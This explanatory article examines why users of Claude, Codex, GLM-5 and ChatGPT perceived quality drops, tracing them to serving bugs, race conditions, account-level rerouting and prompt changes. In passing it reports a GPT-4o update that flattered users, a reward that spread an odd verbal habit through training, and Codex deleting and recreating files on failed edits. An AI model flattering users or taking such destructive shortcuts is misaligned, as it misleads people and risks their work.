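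This bug also did not affect customers on Amazon's and Google's platforms. In the last days of August, a Sonnet 4 user on Anthropic's own service could have encountered misrouting, corrupted output and possibly a missing top token. A Sonnet 4 user on Amazon Bedrock was exposed only to the misrouting, and a Haiku 3.5 user on Anthropic's service only to the missing token. All three could have complained that Claude had become worse that week, even though they may have encountered different faults.

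There is no published figure for how often the top-k operation failed, and Anthropic gives no example of a reply spoiled by the failure. It's therefore impossible to say whether a typical Haiku 3.5 user would have noticed anything in those nine or ten days.

Anthropic's permanent fix was to switch to exact top-k. Its engineers found during the investigation that the exact version was no longer prohibitively slow, and they accepted a small loss of efficiency. They also moved some other operations to fp32 and worked with the XLA team on the compiler. Exact selection can include slightly different tokens near the top-p limit, so Anthropic advises that a few developers might benefit from adjusting that limit. A customer who had tuned a product around the old behaviour could have noticed a change when the fix was made.

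### Older hardware and switched languages in Codex

In OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, a model reads and edits files and runs commands for a developer. Complaints that Codex was performing worse increased around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched a new model for it, GPT-5-Codex. OpenAI saw no immediate sign of a problem in its usage and main product metrics, but it assigned engineers to look for one full-time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025), published on October 31, reports what they found.

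OpenAI ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware in its fleet and got slightly worse results on some of the older equipment. User retention data gave this some support, and OpenAI removed the equipment. In its account, OpenAI doesn't identify the hardware or explain the worse results. One plausible reason is that different chips need different routines, which do arithmetic in a different order or at a different precision. The equipment could also have been defective.

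The fault could affect anyone whose requests the load balancer happened to send to the older machines. OpenAI's sticky routing probably tended to keep a session on the older hardware if it began there, so the whole session would be slightly worse than a colleague's on the same plan and with the same model name.

A slight difference is nearly impossible for one person to notice. Suppose the newer machines complete 70% of a set of programming tasks and the older ones 68%. A tester would need to run roughly 8,400 tasks on each kind of machine to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The older hardware may have made Codex a little worse for many people, but it is a poor explanation for why an individual was sure that something had broken.

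The second finding fits that sort of complaint better. Some users reported that Codex switched languages mid-answer, and OpenAI traced this to a bug in constrained sampling, which forces a model's output into a required format. At each step, the server rules out every token that would break the format and samples from the rest. For example, if a command must begin with "read" or "write", the server blocks any token that doesn't lead to one of those words, regardless of the probability the model assigns it.

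Tibo calls the bug subtle and gives few details, except that it produced "out-of-distribution" token sequences, meaning ones unlike those the model was trained on. That can happen even when the text looks normal to a reader, because the same letters can be divided into tokens in several ways. For example, "project" may nearly always be a single token in a model's training data. If a filter wrongly blocks that token, the server may have to spell the word as "pro" and "ject", and the model then has to continue from a sequence that was rare in its training data. It is not known whether OpenAI's bug worked this way.

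OpenAI published one of the affected Codex answers. It explains in English where a program uses a certain function, then ends with a sentence in Korean. That sentence sensibly advises the developer that, if the function is removed, the code that fills the database with sample data should call another command directly. Only the language was wrong, whereas the Thai greeting in Claude's answers had nothing to do with the question. A Codex user and a Claude user who both reported "random foreign text" that autumn would have been describing faults with little in common.

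OpenAI said the language bug affected under 0.25% of sessions, or fewer than one in 400. The unit matters, as it did for Claude's routing bug. If sessions are independent, a developer who runs 100 of them has a chance of up to $1-(1-0.0025)^{100}$, or about 22%, of meeting the bug at least once. For someone who runs five, the chance is at most a little over 1%. The heaviest users would therefore be much more likely to report the bug, and a casual user who tried to confirm their reports probably wouldn't see it. OpenAI hasn't published what set the affected sessions apart, so it's unclear whether some developers met the bug repeatedly because of the way they worked.

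The investigation found no single large cause that could explain a steady decline in Codex. Tibo attributes the complaints to a combination of changes in behaviour over time and smaller problems. For example, when an edit to a file failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again, so an interruption between the two steps could lose the file. That would have been a serious failure for the user affected, while thousands of others on the same version never triggered it.

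The engineers also ruled out several possible causes, including a real change in the model's input. They compared the exact tokens that reached the model across months of software versions and found two extra line breaks around the description of the available tools. After further analysis, they concluded that the line breaks had no effect on performance. Evaluations also ruled out web search and two months of changes to the prompt.

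How far to trust the overall conclusion is debatable. OpenAI was investigating its own product, and the main work took a single week. "We have not found a conclusive large issue" is also a weaker claim than saying there was none. But OpenAI did publish a list of bugs, which it had no need to do if it wanted to dismiss the complaints, and several small faults can make many users unhappy without any large one. If five independent problems each spoil 1% of sessions, about 5% of sessions go wrong, and the affected users describe five different symptoms. An engineer who looks for a single cause behind those reports will not find one.

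### Garbled output under heavy load

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released its GLM-5 model on February 12, 2026, and soon couldn't add capacity fast enough to handle the traffic. The company apologised on February 21, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *陸AI大模型智譜就GLM Coding Plan出問題致歉 並推補償方案*. It warned that subscribers on its middle plan might run into usage limits at peak times because its servers were so busy.

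GLM-5 users also had a problem that was less obvious than usage limits. During complex programming tasks, the model produced garbled text, repeated itself or inserted rare characters. Z.ai later explained this in a technical post, *Scaling Pain of Coding Agent Serving*. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, an unsigned English summary of the post, describes two faults in how the servers handled the KV cache (stored keys and values). A Chinese digest on the site traeai gives the same two causes, but both rely on the company's own account, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

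At first, Z.ai's engineers couldn't reproduce the problem in a standard test environment, which had no traffic from other users. The same model worked normally there with the same prompts, which suggested that the model itself was sound. When the engineers imitated the live service more closely and raised the load, 3 to 5 requests in every 10,000 went wrong.

#### Late writes into reused memory

The first fault arose from running the two stages of answering a request on separate chips. In the first stage, "prefill", the system reads the whole prompt and computes the keys and values for its tokens. In the second, "decode", it generates the reply one token at a time. Many operators separate the stages because they place different demands on the hardware. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes this arrangement for a later model, GLM-5.2, with four prefill units and one decode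 unit on 24 chips. The prefill chips have to send the keys and values over the network to the decode chips' memory.

Z.ai's fault lay in the timing of that transfer. The repair points to a sequence roughly like this:

1. A request from Ana arrives. The decode side reserves a slot in its memory, and the prefill side starts to write Ana's keys and values into it.
2. The request ends early, perhaps because Ana presses the stop button.
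3. The decode side treats the slot as free and gives it to a request from Ben.
4. The last of Ana's data arrives late and overwrites part of Ben's.
5. The model generates Ben's reply from a mixture of the two.

Damage to Ben's cache can affect the rest of his reply, even though he did nothing unusual. Ana, whose request triggered the collision, had already stopped waiting for an answer. The summary of Z.ai's post mentions garbled text, but not readable passages from one user's conversation appearing in another's.

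Load matters because it shortens the time between steps 2 and 3. On a busy server, the next request takes a freed slot at once, whereas on a quiet one the slot may stay empty until the late data has arrived harmlessly. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, which covers the company's own experience of running GLM models, explains that hundreds of requests can be reading and writing parts of the same physical cache. Programming agents probably made the fault more likely, because their long prompts create more data to write, which leaves more time for a write to be overtaken. A person who asked GLM-5 a short question on a quiet night was therefore unlikely to meet this fault, while a developer with a long session at the busiest hour ran a greater risk.

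To fix the fault, Z.ai made the decode side notify the prefill side when a request ends early, then wait for confirmation that the slot is safe to reuse before giving it to another request. The prefill side confirms this only if it hasn't started writing or has finished all its writes.

#### Reading before the data is ready

The second fault concerned old conversations. Keys and values take up a lot of fast memory, so Z.ai's servers could use a system called HiCache to move them to slower storage and bring them back when a conversation resumed. To save time, the servers began computing while the data was still loading. Nothing made the computation wait for the data it needed, so the model could sometimes read memory that didn't yet hold the right contents. Z.ai changed this so that the computation waits until the necessary data has loaded.

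Faults of this type are called race conditions because the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. They are a common risk when a server does several things at once. LMSYS (2026), written by developers of software for running models, describes two similar risks in models that keep a running summary of the text and overwrite it at every step. If the server copies the summary while the chip is still changing it, or restores an old copy at the wrong moment, the two operations can interfere with each other.

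A fault caused by a race condition is especially hard for a user to prove, because it depends on timing. When a support engineer tries the same prompt later, the timing is different and the answer is probably fine. The user has a screenshot of the nonsense answer, but the company can't reproduce it.

#### How often it happened

Z.ai found that it could catch damaged replies as they were being written by monitoring speculative decoding, in which a fast helper proposes several tokens ahead and the main model accepts or rejects them. In ordinary text, the main model accepts a fair number. If its cache is damaged, its own predictions become erratic and it rejects nearly all the proposed tokens. It accepts nearly all of them if the reply is stuck in a loop, because the next words are easy to guess. Z.ai therefore stops a reply if the average accepted run falls below 1.4 tokens once the reply has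 passed 128 tokens, or if the acceptance rate goes above 96%. These limits may occasionally cut off a healthy reply, such as a long and legitimately repetitive table, but *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* gives no rate of false alarms.

To reduce the pressure on its servers, Z.ai also developed LayerSplit, a scheme in which each chip stores the cache for only some of the model's layers and sends it to the other chips when they need it. In tests of GLM-5.1 with prompts of 40,000 to 120,000 tokens, where servers could reuse 90% of the cached text, the system could process 10% to 132% more work. That should make overload rarer, although the two timing faults needed separate repairs.

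The published failure rates are hard to reconcile. The reproduction had 3 to 5 failures per 10,000 requests, or 0.03% to 0.05%, but the summary puts the rate at "over 0.001%" before the first repair and below 0.0003% afterwards. The most likely explanation is that the reproduction used a deliberately extreme load while the summary's figures come from the live service, where many requests arrive at quiet times, but the summary doesn't confirm this.

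Even the lower rates affect many people at Z.ai's scale, which is hundreds of millions of programming-agent calls a day according to the summary. For every 100 million calls, a rate of 0.001% gives 1,000 damaged replies, and 0.0003% gives 300. If the risk were the same for everyone at all hours, a developer who sends 500 requests a day would have about a 0.5% daily chance of a damaged reply at the earlier rate of 0.001%. But the fault depended on load, so the damaged replies would have been concentrated among people who worked when the servers were busiest.

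## When does the difference really belong to the account or the session?

In February 2026, some programmers who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex got answers from an older model, GPT-5.2, because OpenAI had flagged their accounts for suspected cyber misuse. Switching computers would not have helped them, and a colleague with an unflagged account could send the same prompt without being rerouted. A user who blames the account in a case like this is right, but the flag only determined which model received the request, and neither model had adapted to the user.

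A difference can also belong to a single session. In March and April 2026, a bug in Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, while the same person's other sessions could work normally.

### Why OpenAI moved some accounts to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* presents the switch as a precaution. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. That rating requires extra safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal passwords. It also used automated classifiers to look for signs of suspicious activity, and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity work.

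Classifiers have difficulty distinguishing legitimate security work from an attack, because a security engineer looking for weaknesses in her own company's software does much the same things as an intruder. OpenAI warned that legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, might occasionally trigger the classifiers.

The company didn't say how many accounts were affected. It wrote that it expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", which is a forecast about the share of requests. The share of users could differ, though probably by less than it did in Claude's routing bug. If a flag covers everything an account sends, a small share of requests would mean that a few people had all their requests affected.

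Some of the flags may have come from a software bug, but the evidence is second-hand. In a Hacker News discussion that usefulposter started, the commenter connorshinn wrote that a bug had flagged users it shouldn't have, and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. OpenAI's page on the safeguards covers false positives, which are a different problem. A false positive happens when a classifier mistakes harmless activity, such as a port scan, for an attack, whereas a bug could flag an account that had done nothing suspicious. The result for the user is the same, and in both cases it is an account-level setting.

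#### What users could see

At first, most affected users got no notice that they had been rerouted. According to OpenAI's page, only the latest alpha (early test) version of the Codex command-line tool announced a reroute, and the other versions would do so "in the next few days". A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* passed on a similar statement that notices in all Codex products were still planned. Until then, the request logs showed which model had answered, but few people read them.

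In the Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a Pro subscriber reports that Codex worked normally in the morning, then became much slower and felt different in the afternoon. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found an entry from the evening of February 12 that named "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" as the model. The entry is reasonable evidence that the model was switched, but it includes no reason for the switch.

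Slowness alone would have been a poor clue that a user had been switched to another model. Another forum user complained that GPT-5.3-Codex ran at about a third of the speed of its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on launch day. Someone judging by speed could therefore have suspected a substitution while using the model they had selected.

#### How to get the newer model back

Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex through a programme that OpenAI had announced on February 5 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals had to verify their identity, and companies could apply for a whole team. According to Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), verification involves a photo of a government-issued ID, which the company Persona processes. This is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to fix a web page, and OpenAI recognised that the programme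 would not suit everyone.

Verification may not have worked every time either. The person who posted on Hacker News later added that the switch had come back despite verification. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from that remark whether the verification had failed, the flag had returned, or something else had gone wrong.

### Checking the account or checking the request

OpenAI planned to move "from account-level safety checks to request-level checks in most cases", but gave no date. A false alarm does much less harm when it affects only one request instead of a whole account.

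Suppose 1,000 developers each send 500 harmless requests, and a classifier wrongly flags one request in 10,000. If the service reroutes only the flagged requests to a weaker model, that model answers about 50 of the 500,000. If a single flag moves the whole account to the weaker model, about 49 developers lose the stronger one at some point, and the weaker model answers about 12,000 requests, or roughly 250 for each of those developers. OpenAI hasn't published how many suspicious requests it took to flag an account, and a threshold above one would reduce the damage.

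Request-level checks also change what a false alarm looks like to the user. A developer with a flagged account finds Codex worse at everything, and can confirm that the account is the cause by borrowing a colleague's. Under request-level checks, the same developer might get the weaker model only for work on a login page, and could easily conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex is bad at login pages. A colleague who tried the same task might get the same poor result, because the difference would depend on the content of the request rather than the account.

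Account-level measures continued in Codex. The forum post *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, from August 2026, complains of a warning that didn't identify the activity behind it. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site 404 Media, dates the first reports of a wave of Codex bans to October 12. One person who received a warning or a ban had been examining the software in Samsung televisions. On October 26, an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and promised a fix. Unlike the switch to GPT-5.2, a warning or a ban is obvious to the person who gets it.

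### Visible and silent fallback

A service that won't or can't use the selected model can either refuse the request or fall back to another model. Refusing is more disruptive, but the user knows what happened.

OpenAI's programming interface (API) temporarily blocks customers whose traffic exceeds certain thresholds of suspicious activity, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers its later GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber models. Blocked requests return an error with the code `cyber_policy`, which can appear partway through a streamed reply.

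Under the same rules, one person's behaviour can lead to restrictions on other people. A company that builds a product on the API can attach a separate identifier to each of its end users. If it does, OpenAI may block only the user whose requests look suspicious, after human review and warnings. If it doesn't, OpenAI may block the whole organisation. An accountant could then lose the office chatbot because someone in another department had been testing passwords. For organisations whose data it has agreed not to keep, OpenAI also checks individual requests, probably because it has less stored history to review.

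An account's permissions can also change which model a name refers to. In OpenAI's programme for approved security work, an alias (a general name that points to a specific model) may lead to different models depending on the organisation's access. The documentation warns that two customers could use the same line of code and get different models.

In GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, the models a user can select depend on the subscription. Students lost the ability to select GPT-5.3-Codex by hand on April 27, 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Student GPT-5.3-Codex removal from model picker* (2026). The model remained available through automatic selection, which chooses a model for each request, so a student could get GPT-5.3-Codex for one question and a different model for the next. GitHub described the change as one of a set of temporary measures to keep its individual plans reliable.

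A fault at another company can cause a fallback. On July 20, 2026, GitHub (2026) reported on its status page that the outside provider of GPT-5.3-Codex was returning intermittent errors, and that it was automatically rerouting traffic. GitHub didn't say in its updates where it was sending the requests. If they went to the same model on other servers, the answers should have been about as good. If they went to a different model, some users would have received different answers that evening, and only the status page could have suggested why.

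Users on Reddit have also complained that Claude Code silently passes parts of a task to Haiku, a cheaper Claude model, more often than they expected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. This can be a sensible design for simple subtasks, but these users could see the switch only in detailed logs. One of them pointed out that in an automated process, nobody may notice a poor result until several steps later.

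| Case | What triggers the switch | What the user gets | Where the user can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, February 2026 | A flag for suspected cyber misuse | GPT-5.2 | Request logs, and at first a notice only in the alpha command-line tool |
| OpenAI's API | Suspicious activity by an end user or an organisation | An error | The error code |
| Copilot Student, from April 2026 | The subscription plan | A model chosen automatically | GitHub's announcement |
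| Copilot, July 20, 2026 | Errors at an outside provider | An answer from an unnamed destination | GitHub's status page |
| Claude Code, according to users | The tool hands over part of a task | Some work done by Haiku | Detailed logs |

### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code users complained for about six weeks that the tool had gotten worse, but they described very different symptoms. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, which also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

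| Change | Start | End | Models | Who was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who kept the default |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | People who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | People on a version with the new prompt |

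From March 26 to April 7, both the lower effort and the deletion bug could affect a user. Between April 10 and April 16, an up-to-date copy of Claude Code had none of the three problems. A user who thought Claude had improved and then got worse again may have been right, although the underlying model in their sessions had not changed.

#### The lower default effort

"Effort" is a setting that controls how long Claude reasons before it answers or acts. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default to high. Some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results for most tasks with much less waiting, so the company made medium the default on March 4 and explained the change in a message inside the product.

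Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and made the effort setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. On April 7 Anthropic restored high effort as the default, and it later gave Opus 4.7 a higher default, "xhigh".

Two colleagues with the same model and plan could get different results in March because one had raised the effort setting by hand. Anthropic had announced the change, but a user who had dismissed the message could easily have thought the change was hidden.

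#### The length limit

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, which Anthropic says makes it better at hard problems but also makes its replies more expensive to produce. When Anthropic released the model on April 16, it added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm.

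Anthropic then ran broader evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. It published no figure for Sonnet 4.6.

The drop plausibly occurred because a model's earlier text affects what it generates next. When the model writes out why a test failed before editing a file, that explanation can guide the edit, and a 25-word limit may leave no room for it. Anthropic doesn't confirm this mechanism, and it attributes the drop to the limit combined with other prompt changes.

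A 3% drop is small for one person. If it means 3 percentage points, the length limit spoiled about one extra task in 33, and the other evaluations didn't show even that. Someone who thought Claude Code had collapsed on April 17 had probably also run into another problem or had bad luck. People who first tried Opus 4.7 in Claude Code that week had never seen the model there without the limit, so they may have blamed the new model for a fault in its instructions.

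InfoQ also repeats a Reddit user's claim that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user got better results with a script written to counteract five bad habits, and InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. The support is weak because the script targeted several things at once, including guidance that discouraged the model from rereading files.

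### What the bug deleted, turn by turn

The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning depended on what had happened in a session, so it is the clearest case of a difference between two of the same user's sessions.

When Claude works through a task, its reasoning normally becomes part of the conversation that Claude Code re-sends with every request, so the model can use its reasons for earlier edits as well as the edits themselves. The extra text takes little computation while it is in the servers' cache, but the cache entry expires during a long pause.

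That can use a lot of the user's allowance. InfoQ reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a conversation of 900,000 tokens sits idle for an hour and the next message can use up a significant part of the allowance, particularly on the cheaper Pro plan. At the cache prices Anthropic listed in October 2025, reading those tokens from the cache cost as much as 90,000 ordinary tokens, while processing and storing them again cost as much as 1,125,000. The allowances may not follow the prices exactly, but the gap explains why Anthropic wanted to shorten old conversations.

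Anthropic planned for Claude Code to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, and then let the reasoning build up again. Because of a coding mistake, Claude Code repeated the deletion with every request for as long as the program kept running. Each request included an instruction for Anthropic's servers to keep only the latest block of reasoning.

The table shows an invented session in which each turn produces one block of reasoning, numbered R1, R2 and so on. The assumed plan was to delete the oldest blocks permanently.

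| Turn | Reasoning the model should receive | Reasoning it received because of the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | None yet |
| 2 | R1 | R1 |
| 3 | R1, R2 | R1, R2 |
| *Pause of 70 minutes* | | |
| 4 | R3 | R3 |
| 5 | R3, R4 | R4 |
| 6 | R3, R4, R5 | R5 |
| 7 | R3, R4, R5, R6 | R6 |

Suppose the session belongs to Lena, a developer repairing an invoicing program. In turn 3, Claude works out that a database column called `customer_ref` must keep its awkward name because a nightly billing script uses it, so Claude makes the repair elsewhere. Lena then goes to lunch. When she returns for turn 4, everything still works because R3, the reasoning from turn 3, is the one block that survives the planned deletion.

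In turn 5, Lena asks Claude to make the names in the program consistent. The model now receives R4 but not R3. It can still see what it did from Lena's messages, its own visible replies and the edited files, but it no longer has the reason for leaving the column alone unless one of those replies mentioned the billing script. It may rename the column and break the billing, or reopen the same files to work out what it had already established, and Lena would call this forgetfulness.

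Interrupting Claude during a task made things worse. If Lena typed "check the tests too" while Claude was reading a series of files in turn 7, her message started a new turn. The next request kept only the latest reasoning and dropped what Claude had concluded from the earlier files, although it was still working on the same job. Anthropic describes Claude as continuing to act "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing".

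Anthropic believes the repeated deletion also explains why some users reported reaching their usage limits unusually fast, a complaint that had seemed unrelated. Each deletion changed text that the servers had already cached, so they had to process part of the conversation again on every turn.

#### Who was spared

Lena's colleague Tom could have used the same model on the same afternoon without Claude Code deleting anything, as long as he never left a session idle for more than an hour. Lena would also have been fine in a new session. But if she mostly worked in long sessions and left them open during meetings, she would have hit the bug nearly every day, and she might well have decided that Claude got worse in the afternoons or had trouble with large projects.

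Her stale sessions also had to run on an affected version between March 26 and April 10, with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. Even then, the bug may not have affected her, because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. That change also made the bug hard for Anthropic to reproduce. Anthropic has not published how many sessions were affected.

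Restarting the program would probably have helped, since the faulty setting lasted only as long as the running process. But the fault was in Anthropic's software and could return after the next long pause, so it would not be quite right to conclude from a successful restart either that the account was fine or that the trouble lay in Lena's computer.

Anthropic says none of the three changes affected its API. A company that called Opus 4.6 from its own program supplied its own system prompt, chose its own effort level and decided what reasoning to send back. The deletions did use a feature of the API, but the API was carrying out a faulty instruction from the harness.

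Some users suspected Anthropic of trying to save money, and one commenter quoted by InfoQ thought "latency" was a convenient excuse for making idle sessions as cheap as possible. Anthropic gives two reasons for the change, a faster return to an old session and a lower cost for the user. Shorter conversations presumably reduce its own costs too, so the motives are hard to separate. But Anthropic planned only a single deletion, and the bug probably made these sessions more expensive to serve by causing cache misses.

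### Long sessions in Codex

Codex had a milder problem that depended on the session and didn't require a long pause. When a conversation becomes too long for the model's context window, Codex can "compact" it by replacing the earlier part with a summary. In their 2025 investigation, Tibo and the Codex team confirmed with evaluations that performance falls the more times a session is compacted, and found that a growing share of sessions used compaction.

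Part of the trouble was that a later summary could summarize an earlier one. If each summary keeps 80% of the details that will matter later (an invented figure), about 51% remain after three compactions. The lost details could include the developer's instruction not to touch a certain file. In a fresh session on the same account, the model would still have the full instruction, so the user would get better work.

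OpenAI changed the software to avoid summaries of summaries, and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate. This loss of accuracy is partly a limit of any model with a finite context window, and users can reduce it by starting a new conversation for each task. A user who keeps one conversation going for a week may otherwise think Codex is putting less effort into their project.

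### A habit trained under one personality

Training can also make a model behave differently depending on a user's settings. In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often in its metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, its use of "goblin" rose 175% and "gremlin" 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated among people who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT:

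$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

The Nerdy personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which explains some of this. The larger cause was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones, making similar answers more likely. OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problems that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the score meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour the answers with those words.

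OpenAI had applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins without the prompt, though much rarer, grew by nearly the same proportion. One likely reason is that the company reused some of the model's answers as training examples. An answer that mentioned goblins earned a high score, became an example for later training and made the next version more likely to mention them.

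A user who had chosen ChatGPT's Nerdy personality and saw it mention goblins three times in a week might have thought it had picked up their taste for fantasy novels. A friend using the default personality would probably have seen no goblins. Changing the personality would have removed most of these mentions, but moving to another server would not have helped, because the habit was in the model itself.

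OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did outside the Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions, then published a command for users who wanted to remove it.

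## How do faults that reach everyone look different?

When a fault reaches everyone, an affected user can usually find others with the same problem, but how quickly depends on the symptom. In February 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with nonsense, and people were comparing examples within hours. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, caused it to flatter people. Everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT got the update, but each person saw praise for their own ideas, which is much easier than nonsense to mistake for a personal response.

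The nonsense came from a calculation error on OpenAI's servers, whereas the company had accidentally trained the flattery into the model.

### ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024

Many of the faulty replies began normally. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *Weird chatgpt bug, typing words without any sense* had asked GPT-4 whether sheer curtains could go on top of blackout curtains. The reply opened with sound advice about a double curtain rod, then called the arrangement "an appealing element of window topography", and several paragraphs later read "A plan at trust. Yours to draw as you may!" When the user asked where the answer had gone wrong, the model produced more nonsense. Roach's *ChatGPT shortly devolved into an AI mess* describes other replies that switched in and out of Spanish, contained made-up words or repeated "Happy listening!" over and over.

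OpenAI introduced the bug on February 20 but hasn't published the hour. Complaints began that afternoon, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes ‘off the rails’ with gibberish answers* (2024). At 3:40 p.m. Pacific time, OpenAI wrote on its status page that it was investigating. Seven minutes later it said it had identified the problem, and shortly before 5 p.m. it said it was monitoring the situation.

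The time the trouble ended is less clear. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) dates the message that ChatGPT was operating normally to 07:14 UTC on February 21, about seven and a half hours after the first notice. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* puts the message at 11:14 a.m. Eastern time, nine hours later. *'Haunted' ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024), an AFP report in the Mail & Guardian, also reports that more than 16 hours passed before the message appeared.

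The press version is probably right about the message. In 404 Media's *ChatGPT started speaking gibberish*, the reporter tested ChatGPT on Wednesday morning and found no fault, while the status page still carried the monitoring notice. The times on OpenAI's status page also don't always record when the company posted an update. OpenAI's *Degraded gpt-4o (gpt-4o-2024-08-06) performance* (2025), which covers a later incident, includes an update dated March 12 that describes a problem lasting until the afternoon of March 13. The nonsense may therefore have stopped for many users hours before OpenAI said so, though Gizmodo saw complaints still arriving early on Wednesday.

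#### Wrong numbers at the token-choice step

OpenAI (2024) said that an optimisation had introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses tokens. A language model represents tokens as numbers, and the bug made it choose slightly wrong numbers, so the resulting words made no sense together. The underlying error was in the inference kernels, small programs that each carry out an operation on a graphics chip (GPU), such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The kernels gave incorrect results "in certain GPU configurations".

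Taken literally, this explanation could mean that the model picked a suitable token and the software then used a different token's number. It could also mean that the kernels miscalculated the probabilities, so sampling too often drew an unsuitable token.

The second reading fits the replies better. Neighbouring numbers in a model's vocabulary often stand for unrelated words, so a systematic mix-up would probably have produced nonsense from the first word. The curtain reply was sensible for a whole paragraph. Occasional bad draws would give that pattern. If, for illustration, one token in 100 is a bad choice, the chance that a passage contains none depends heavily on its length:

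$$0.99^{50}\approx 61\%,\qquad 0.99^{500}\approx 0.7\%$$

Most replies would have no errors in their first few sentences, but almost every long answer would have at least one by the end. Each bad token also becomes part of the text that the model continues from, so one odd phrase makes another more likely. That may be why asking the model to examine its own mistake made things worse.

Before OpenAI published its explanation, Ars Technica collected experts' guesses about the cause. These guesses included a temperature setting that was too high, lost text from earlier in the conversation, a test of a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, and a bug in ChatGPT's recently introduced memory feature.

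Temperature was a reasonable guess. A temperature of $T$ changes each token's probability from $p_i$ to

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at temperature $T=1$. At $T=2$ they become about 70%, 22% and 7%, so the least likely token appears seven times as often. A kernel that accidentally flattened the probabilities the same way would produce the same kind of text as a wrong temperature setting. Users could recognise the symptom at once but couldn't tell which fault caused it.

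The guess about memory, if correct, would have meant something very different for users. A feature tied to the individual user was still a plausible cause, even though thousands of people were looking at similar screenshots.

### Did the gibberish reach everyone?

Journalists treated the fault as general, with some reason. People posted matching examples on Reddit, X and OpenAI's forum. Gizmodo found one user who reported the problem in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large companies, which suggests it wasn't limited to one kind of subscription. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Glitch Disrupts User Interactions with Nonsensical Outputs* refers to widespread reports, but it draws on five news articles, so it isn't a separate measurement.

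OpenAI's explanation is the best reason to doubt that the fault reached everyone. A "GPU configuration" could mean a type of chip, the number of chips that share a model or the version of the software on them, and OpenAI doesn't specify which. If some of its servers had a different configuration, those servers would have returned normal answers. OpenAI did not publish the share of requests or users affected.

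Roach reports that some users could use ChatGPT without trouble, but also that the fault seemed related to GPT-4. Those users may have been on GPT-3.5, an older model that ChatGPT also offered. In that case the fault could have hit every GPT-4 request without affecting them, and it would count as global for the affected model. If some of them were using GPT-4, the fault was partial. His report doesn't include enough detail to tell which. The journalists' tests don't help either, because 404 Media and Gizmodo ran theirs on Wednesday morning and Roach ran his when the problem already seemed to be over.

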